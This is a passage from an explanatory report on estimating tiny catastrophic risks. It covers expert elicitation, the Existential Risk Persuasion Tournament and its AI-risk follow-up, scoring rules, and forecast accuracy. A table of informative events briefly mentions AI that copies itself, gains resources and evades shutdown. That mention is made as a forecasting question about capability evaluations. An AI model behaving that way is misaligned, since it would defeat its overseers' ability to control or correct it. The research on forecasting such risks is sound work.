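To estimate the risk if the argument is wrong, we can sensibly start with the prior we held before reading the report and adjust it for the type of flaw. After an arithmetical slip, the right answer may be a thousand times higher and still tiny, whereas a failure of theory can leave almost no basis for an estimate. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a slip, in which case the risk is one in a million, and a 0.1% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possible slip adds 1 in 100 million to the total risk, while the possible failure of theory adds one in a million, even though it is ten times less likely. The objection still has force because these probabilities are judgments, not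 measurements. We can use the correction to show that a published estimate of one in a billion is unreliable, but it is less useful for producing a better estimate.

Critics also worry that the method could justify any fear, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two dangers cancel out. Colliders are different because physicists had described how these machines might make a black hole. Johnson complains that some physicists blurred this distinction by joking that quantum mechanics also gives the LHC a tiny chance of producing dragons.

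The reply is less convincing when someone invents a mechanism for the pencil. But only so many such stories can deserve a high probability. If someone lists a million different ways for the world to end this year, and at most one can happen, their average probability cannot be more than one in a million. We need some evidence specific to one of them to consider it more likely than the rest.

Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should accept published figures, the estimate in their example is 0.9 × one in a billion (the published figure) plus 0.1 × one in a million (their figure). That is about one in 10 million, still about a hundred times the published figure.

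### A checklist for very small probabilities

1. **Find out whether the figure is an estimate or an upper limit, and over what period.** Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticises Dar and colleagues for claiming that their limit made RHIC safe to run for 500 million years. At 2 in a billion per year, the limit allowed a 63% chance of destroying the Earth in that time.
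2. **Trace the number to a calculation.** The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that wartime scientists had put the risk of an atomic bomb destroying the world at just under three in a million. Kent found no such figure in their analysis, and Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made it up.
3. **Compare quoted figures with the original.** Kent doubled one of the RHIC limits by mistake and corrected it only in 2015, after Johnson asked about it.
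4. **Ask how the theory, the model and the calculation could each fail.** Look especially for routes to disaster that the report never mentions.
5. **See who has tried to prove it wrong.** Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication, and a "red team" that argues for the danger while a "blue team" attempts an objective assessment.
6. **Check the method against smaller disasters.** If it also predicts common events, their frequency can show whether it works.
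7. **Look for one mistake that would defeat every argument.** Five arguments that share an assumption may be little better than one.
8. **Multiply a range of values for P(not A) by a range for P(X|not A).** If even the lowest result is far above the published figure, use the range instead.
9. **Do the same for the alternative.** Cancelling an experiment or choosing another technology may carry unknown risks too, and only the difference should affect the decision.

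## Asking people and combining their answers

Most estimates of unprecedented risks depend partly on someone's opinion, even if only for one step in a chain or for the chance that the argument is flawed. Asking several people guards against one person's blind spots. Researchers have to decide whom to ask, whether those people should talk to each other, and how to combine their answers into one.

### Four ways to ask

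In a single survey, such as the 2008 Oxford survey or any of the AI Impacts surveys, each person answers once and alone, and the researcher reports the median. The method is cheap. Because nobody sees anyone else's answer, individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes that most of the group shares remain, so the result depends heavily on who replies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that, among the AI experts surveyed, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. A single survey can't show whether learning the arguments made people worried or whether people who were already worried sought out the arguments.

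The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, adds an exchange of reasons. Experts answer privately and explain their answers. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again. This continues for a few rounds, usually until the answers stop changing. Anonymity guards against deference to the most senior expert, and the exchange lets one expert correct a fact that the others had wrong. But people may move towards the middle because they dislike standing out, so agreement after three rounds is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who never compared answers.

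Roger Cooke, a mathematician and risk analyst, devised a way to give some experts more weight than others. The analyst first asks the experts test questions to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, and the true value should lie between the low and the high 90% of the time. An expert whose ranges contain the true value on only 8 of 20 questions, rather than about 18, gets almost no weight. Among experts who pass this test, those with narrower ranges get more weight. Suppose three experts put a risk at 2%, 10% and 30%, with weights of 70%, 30% and zero. The combined estimate is 4.4%, compared with a plain average of 14%.

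Cooke's method reduces the influence of people who are confident but often wrong, but it requires test questions that resemble the real one. An analyst can test a volcanologist on past eruptions, but can't write similar questions about AI takeover because none has happened.

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer the same resolvable questions, share their reasoning, update as often as they like and compete for prizes. The organisers later score the forecasts against what happened. This guards against vagueness and laziness, because forecasters know that somebody will check. For questions about 2100, the check comes too late, so the organisers of the largest tournament on existential risk had to find a substitute.

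### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, although the Forecasting Research Institute's online series *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives the two figures the other way round. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank staff who study existential risk in general. There were 59 questions, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them, in four stages:

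1. Everyone made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and both discussed and updated their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each merged team read another team's reasoning and could update again.

The institute paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded other people and for accurate predictions of what other participants would forecast.

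The table gives the median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. For each separate cause, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
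| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely of these causes to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was much more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone. Dividing their median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives roughly a 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction, and about 18% for an AI catastrophe. The two groups differed most on AI in percentage points, but the largest ratio between their estimates was a hundredfold, for extinction from engineered pathogens.

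*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the danger of engineered pandemics. It treats these forecasts as the "gold standard" for its purpose but warns that they may be wrong. They are the most carefully collected of their kind. However, the tournament's designers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups closer to agreement, and it did not. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

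### Why the debate failed to close the gap

In theory, this should not happen. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people must hold the same probability if they start from the same prior and their current probabilities are common knowledge among them. The result depends on the shared prior, because two people who start far apart can respond to the same evidence exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still end far apart.

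Participants offered more practical reasons in the comments on the institute's announcement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Teams had a dozen or so members, mostly anonymous, and another participant doubted that comment threads were suitable for discussing such complicated subjects. A commenter also pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Poor discussion probably did some harm, but it does not explain why even the most active people hardly changed their forecasts.

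The groups also came from different circles. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members take existential risk unusually seriously. That helps explain why the groups' initial views differed. It is less clear why their different backgrounds would have stopped them from learning from each other, though one participant suspected that loyalty to a team or a movement made people stubborn.

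The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions because nobody would ever embarrass them with the answer. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The overestimate does suggest a bias. The difference between long-run and short-run forecasts is weaker evidence, because a person who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous after 2040 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024.

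Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, offered a simpler explanation: many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Unlike most of the other explanations, this one was easy to test by giving a few people much more time on AI alone.

### The follow-up on AI risk

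For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in April and May 2023. In the XPT, the eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts on AI risk or researchers who knew AI well. The organisers expected them to give more than a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

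This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The skeptics did assigned reading and questioned outside specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, summarised that person's view and looked for events that would shift the estimate. The median skeptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

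The medians moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

When asked for the best points on each side, both groups gave lists that largely matched what their opponents had written, so ignorance of the other side's arguments was not the main obstacle. Skeptics knew the arguments about competition between laboratories and the difficulty of alignment, and concerned participants knew the argument that killing everyone is hard and would take many steps. Alexander's explanation looks much weaker after this experiment, although a summary is only a modest test of understanding and some participants complained of being misunderstood.

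### Which events would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for informative events and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all due to resolve by 2030. The table shows some of the most informative questions. The last two columns give each group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe from AI if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event (concerned, skeptics) | Concerned, if it happens | Skeptics, if it happens |
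|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25% | 1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20%, 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are in a declared war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| A panel chosen by the concerned group accepts a solution to alignment in principle | 5%, 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
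| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30%, 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40%, 20% | 25% | 0.75% |

For each group, the most informative of these questions was whether people like them would change their minds. Skeptics would raise their estimate tenfold if superforecasters became worried, but would not change it if alignment researchers became less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because people expect colleagues they trust to change their minds only in response to important news.

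Several popular topics mattered very little. The median person in either group would learn nothing about the risk from finding out whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year, or whether the government would require testing of AI systems before release.

The METR question did most to bring the groups together. One typical pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, started at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If METR did not find them, Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19. Their combined estimate of the chance of the finding was about 22%, which gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, roughly 5% smaller than the initial gap. Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the concerned side lowering its forecasts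 if METR does not find the abilities.

Skeptics could not have expected to move far, since their conditional forecasts have to be consistent with their overall forecast. Someone at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise their forecast to 1%. The small groups also make the individual figures less reliable. The concerned group's median forecast if AI killed growing numbers of people was 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% on a version that got about an hour.

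### What the two sides still disagreed about

Much of the remaining dispute was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the skeptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause one of a wider set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or very low human well-being.

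The two groups do agree, but it is easy to overstate how much, because the longer period and the wider set of outcomes both raise the skeptics' figure. Definitions alone cannot explain the gap before 2100. The skeptics still gave a 1% probability, and the concerned group 32%, to AI killing more than 60% of humanity by then, which does not require killing people in remote places.

The different dates reflected different starting points. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Personality may also play a part. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experience, but nobody measured either trait.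 In the XPT itself, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests a difference in general outlook more than a specific disagreement about AI.

Participants in such projects often fail to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. The organisers of the AI project picked people because they disagreed strongly, so the gap between 0.12% and 20% does not show how far apart typical informed people are.

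### Rewarding honesty when nobody can collect

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, argue that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit the subject badly because no tournament can pay the winners after an extinction. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict each other's judgments. The main technique is reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two teams that cannot communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the error.

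If you expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, your best guess at their answer is your best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a Schelling point here, an answer people can settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

Other answers could play the same role. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win only if their answers match. They could all write zero without doing any research, and nobody would gain by changing their answer. This changes if Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group, say Anna, always does the research. If everyone also believes that careful research leads to the same figure, Bob and Charlie have to do the research too in order to match her.

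Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the scheme can go wrong:

- Forecasters may think the other team is biased and predict the bias. Choosing people with good records makes this less tempting.
- Someone may know a fact that the other team has missed, and leave it out. Large teams help: if each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%.
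- People may be lazy. Organisers can require everyone to contribute to a shared discussion and can reward good explanations.
- Friends on opposite teams may collude, which anonymity makes harder.

They tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online made ten forecasts for the end of that month, about COVID-19 cases, the weather, oil prices and similar topics. The experimenters randomly assigned them to three groups. Prizes went to those closest to the real outcomes in one group, to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters in another (reciprocal scoring), and by lottery in the third. Median error, measured in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, was −0.53 with real outcomes, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery, where lower is better. On a second measure that used each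 person's whole range of estimates, the real-outcomes group did slightly better than the reciprocal-scoring group, at −0.61 against −0.51.

This is good evidence that people try about as hard when predicting a respected panel's answers as when predicting actual events. The superforecasters in the experiment were more accurate than any other group on the main measure, but they were forecasting a few weeks ahead, so the result is not evidence that a panel knows anything about 2100.

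A second study, in the summer of 2020, shows what happens when a whole group is wrong. Two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predicted American deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies. The teams had no contact, but they ranked the policies in much the same order (a correlation of 0.83). Their pooled forecast without new policies was 280,000 deaths in 2020, but the true figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the total had reached 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who had foreseen the real numbers and knew that the other team had not would have lost money by reporting them. In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the difference was small on average.

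The same problem affects the XPT's finding that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. Predicting others well might be a sign of good judgment, but it could also come from holding a typical view. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and anyone who does so will predict the group well if their own view happens to be near the middle, even if the middle is wrong.

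### Combining the answers

Suppose three people estimate a risk at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. Their mean is 7%, their median is 1%, and the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to a probability of 1.3%. The last figure comes from converting each probability to odds (1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 1 to 4), multiplying the three together, taking the cube root and converting the result back to a probability. The table shows what happens when one person changes their estimate.

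| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 1.3% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 40% | 13.7% | 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 20% | 7.0% | 1% | 0.14% |

The mean is right if you think one of the three has the correct probability and have no idea which. Also, if each person's figures for mutually exclusive causes add up to their figure for the total, the means do too, which is not generally true of the other two methods. The drawback is that the highest forecast almost determines the result, while lowering the 0.1% forecast to one in a million would barely change it.

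The median is resistant to wild guesses and to typing errors, which one of the 11 skeptics made at first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median forecast on the XPT's resolved questions was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants. But in a group split into two camps, the median depends mostly on which camp is larger. If six people say 20% and five say 0.1%, the median is 20%, and replacing one of the six with someone who says 0.1% would change it to 0.1%. A median for all 169 XPT participants would depend on how many of each kind the organisers had recruited.

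The geometric mean of odds treats a move from 1% to 0.1% as about as important as a move from 1% to 10%. It also fits well with Bayes' rule. If all three people learn something that is five times as likely when the danger is real, their combined odds also rise fivefold, and the result is 6.4% whether we combine their forecasts before or after they learn it. With the ordinary mean, combining before gives 27% and combining after gives 20%. The weakness of the geometric mean, shown in the last row of the table, is that one extremely low forecast pulls the result down, and a single forecast of zero makes it zero.

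Some forecasters go further and extremise, which means pushing the combined figure away from 50%, usually by raising the odds to a power above 1. They do this because an average understates the combined weight of independent evidence. If three people start at 50%, and each finds an independent clue that takes them to 80%, the three clues together justify about 98%. Extremising has improved accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

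Extremising can move tiny probabilities in the wrong direction. Raising the odds in the first row to the power 1.5 cuts 1.3% to 0.16%. But suppose three people all began at 0.1% and each found independent evidence that took them to 1%. Together, their evidence justifies about 51%, while extremising would return them to 0.1%. The combined forecast should move further from the prior, but extremising moves it further from 50%, which is a poor prior for extinction. People who estimate extinction risk have also mostly read the same arguments, so their forecasts may contain little independent evidence. It is safer not to extremise, and to publish the separate forecasts, or at least each camp's median, beside any combined number.

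### Very small probabilities

Few people have a feel for the difference between one in ten thousand and one in ten million. The skeptics in the AI project counted as a single camp, yet their initial estimates ran from 0.0000001% to 3%, a thirty-million-fold range. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ordinary scoring does little to correct errors in very small probabilities.

The format of a question can affect the answer more than the respondent's knowledge does. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. This is probably because the two formats bring different examples to mind. People usually see percentages used for things like elections, where the answer lies between 5% and 95%, and 1% feels like the bottom of the scale. They see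 long odds in lotteries, where one in a million is normal.

An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's participants were less vulnerable to this effect, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but another commenter replied that an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the answer a thousandfold, and asked whether the experts' median for AI would have been one in 50,000 under the other format. Only an experiment on experts and superforecasters could show how much the format affects their answers.

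Even the order of the risks is uncertain. The superforecasters thought extinction from nuclear war about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens. In *The Precipice*, Ord guessed that engineered pathogens posed over thirty times as much existential risk as nuclear war. Extinction and existential risk are defined differently, but hardly differently enough to explain the reversal.

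Anyone collecting such estimates can ask for both a percentage and a "1 in how many", and ask people to reconsider if the two disagree. A scale of familiar risks might also help. One commenter proposed a list running from a coin toss down to the lifetime chance of dying from lightning, given as 0.0003%. The list could itself become an anchor, so half the respondents should get a different one. Another approach is to split the estimate, as Baum does. Respondents could estimate the chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, and then the chance that such a disaster would kill everyone. Each of those answers is more likely to fall in the range where people have some practice.

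## Testing forecasters against outcomes

When one panel puts the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and another at 6%, nobody can score the two forecasts yet. Researchers have scored many shorter-range forecasts by the same people, or by people like them, but it is not obvious how much a good score on those should count when comparing the panels.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast and the outcome. If f is the forecast probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

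Brier score = (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here a forecast of 90% scores 0.11 if the event happens and 2.30 if it doesn't.

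Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between forecast and outcome, and Dana thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. If she says 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she says 0%, she expects only 0.3, so she does better by hiding her real view. Under the Brier score, she expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.3 for saying 0%.

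More generally, someone who believes p and reports f has an expected Brier score of:

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when f equals p. The expected log score is −p × ln(f) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − f). Its slope with respect to f is (1 − p)/(1 − f) − p/f, which is negative when f is below p and positive when f is above it, so this score is also lowest at f = p.

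The Brier and log scores differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get nearly equal Brier scores of 0.980 and 0.998, but log scores of 4.6 and 6.9. A forecast of 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recommend the log score for cataclysms because it gives forecasters a strong reason not to dismiss such events.

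A score means little without something to compare it with. If 12% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 12% chance is perfectly calibrated and gets a respectable Brier score of about 0.11. But this forecaster has shown no resolution, the ability to tell which events will happen. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with simple rules, such as "always predict no change", that anyone could follow without knowing the subject.

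### How slowly rare events separate forecasters

Suppose a set of events each has a 1% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.1%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 10, and each one that doesn't happen multiplies them by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The logarithm of the odds then grows on average by:

0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0141 per question

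The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so it takes about 210 independent questions to reach odds of 20 to 1. That logarithm is also the gap between the two forecasters' total log scores, so a reader can use the gap directly in Bayes' rule.

The figure of 210 is an average, and the actual result depends on a handful of events.

| Events among 210 questions | Chance of this | Odds favouring the 1% forecaster |
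|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 1 to 7 |
| One | 26% | 1.5 to 1 |
| Two | 27% | 15 to 1 |
| Three or more | 35% | At least 150 to 1 |

In the first row, the evidence favors the wrong forecaster. The Brier score is wrong more often, because it ranks the 0.1% forecaster ahead after either no events or one event, and there is a 38% chance of getting one of those results. Rarer events require more questions, with about 2,100 needed to tell a correct forecast of 1 in 1,000 from a forecast of 1 in 10,000.

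The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, which real questions often aren't. One pandemic could settle fifty questions about hospitals, travel and economic growth at once. Sempere illustrates the practical consequence with a catastrophe that has a 2% chance of happening each year. It takes 50 years on average to happen, and until it does, people who say roughly 0% have better records than people who say 2%. After 20 years, there is still a 67% chance that the people who said 0% are ahead.

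### Skill over years and decades

The best-known early evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts for probabilities of political and economic outcomes, mostly one to five years ahead, and published the results in 2005. Specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and to beat simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and economic conditions. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy "declined toward chance five years out", a remark that sceptics of long-range forecasting often repeat. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked up the published scores and found a smaller decline than the remark had led him to expect.

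The term "superforecaster" comes from Tetlock's next study, the Good Judgment Project. According to *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, the combined forecasts of the project's best amateurs repeatedly beat those of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives Brier scores of 0.146 for superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters. Most of the project's forecasts covered only the next one to six months.

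A footnote in Muehlhauser's Open Philanthropy review gives unpublished results from the project for slightly longer periods. About 375 days before a question closed, regular forecasters were roughly no better than chance at picking the right side of 50%. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods, but it is also compatible with other patterns, since a year is a small part of the time to 2100.

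Muehlhauser had hoped to learn more from old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, but found many of them impossible to grade. A forecast from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts will be in use between 1972 and 1988" without defining "reliable". Another predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but researchers found two sources with substantially different figures. Few forecasters had stated probabilities, and there was rarely a simple rule to compare their forecasts with. For some of the most prominent studies, apparently no one connected with the study had ever checked its forecasts. Because of these problems, past exercises can't settle whether long-range forecasting works.

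### Twenty-five years of nuclear and border forecasts

Tetlock had also collected 25-year forecasts, which he and his colleagues could finally score in 2022. In 1988 and 1997, a total of 47 forecasters judged which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance. The table gives average Brier scores. The "base rate" column scores a rule based on how often the events actually happened, which no forecaster could have known in advance.

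| Question | Base rate | No change | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

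In forecasts looking 25 years ahead, specialists in nuclear proliferation gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in borders had no such advantage over non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because the requirements for building a bomb are better understood scientifically than the causes of secession. Averaging people's forecasts helped in both subjects, and helped most with the 25-year forecasts.

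This is evidence of skill over a quarter of a century, and it contradicts the view that such forecasting is impossible, but it is thin. The 15 nuclear specialists spent about a minute on each country, and their advantage at spotting future nuclear powers rests on only India, Pakistan and North Korea. The answer scale had steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought a risk was 2% had to write zero, and about 65% of all answers were zero.

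The researchers also tested how much the ranking depended on luck. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13%. No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better on questions about nuclear war, with an average log score of 0.09 against 0.21 (lower is better). A single attack by 2007 would have changed those scores to 3.21 and 2.63, reversing the ranking without making anyone's reasoning in 1997 better or worse. For the next hundred years, the two groups gave nearly the same probability of nuclear war, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more skilled would not help anyone choose between their answers.

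### The first results from the XPT

Researchers could use the XPT to compare participants' short-range accuracy with their views on extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of its shorter-range questions had answers, on subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a participant near the bottom 3% of the tournament.

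Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. There was weak evidence that the median forecast beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

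AI was an exception to the pattern of slow change. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved. The first three rows cover standard tests of language models on mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
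| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake on green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both subjects, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Such differences can offset each other, so two groups can disagree about a lot and still get similar overall scores.

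The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about AI, pandemics or nuclear war than inaccurate ones. Neither side in the debate about extinction can therefore claim support from its short-range record. Short-range and long-range forecasting skill may still be related, because 38 questions measure accuracy only roughly and nobody knows which long-range estimates are right.

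### Forecasts of AI since then

AI progress has been fast enough to produce a second set of results within a year or two. The largest source is LEAP, which surveys its panel every month and will run for three years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The panel has more than 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in the AI industry or on policy. It also includes 60 superforecasters, some from the tournament in which Tetlock's team competed (Forecasting Research Institute, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*). Members of the public answer too. Many questions cover the same quantity at several dates, so an early result can show whose later forecasts deserve more attention. Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and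 colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.7 million words of these explanations.

Two other sources are useful for comparison. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and the research organisation Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents were early in their careers in AI, and half expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own answers as a LEAP panelist.

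| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), difficult programming problems, in 2026 | LEAP experts, late 2025 | 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
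| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% |
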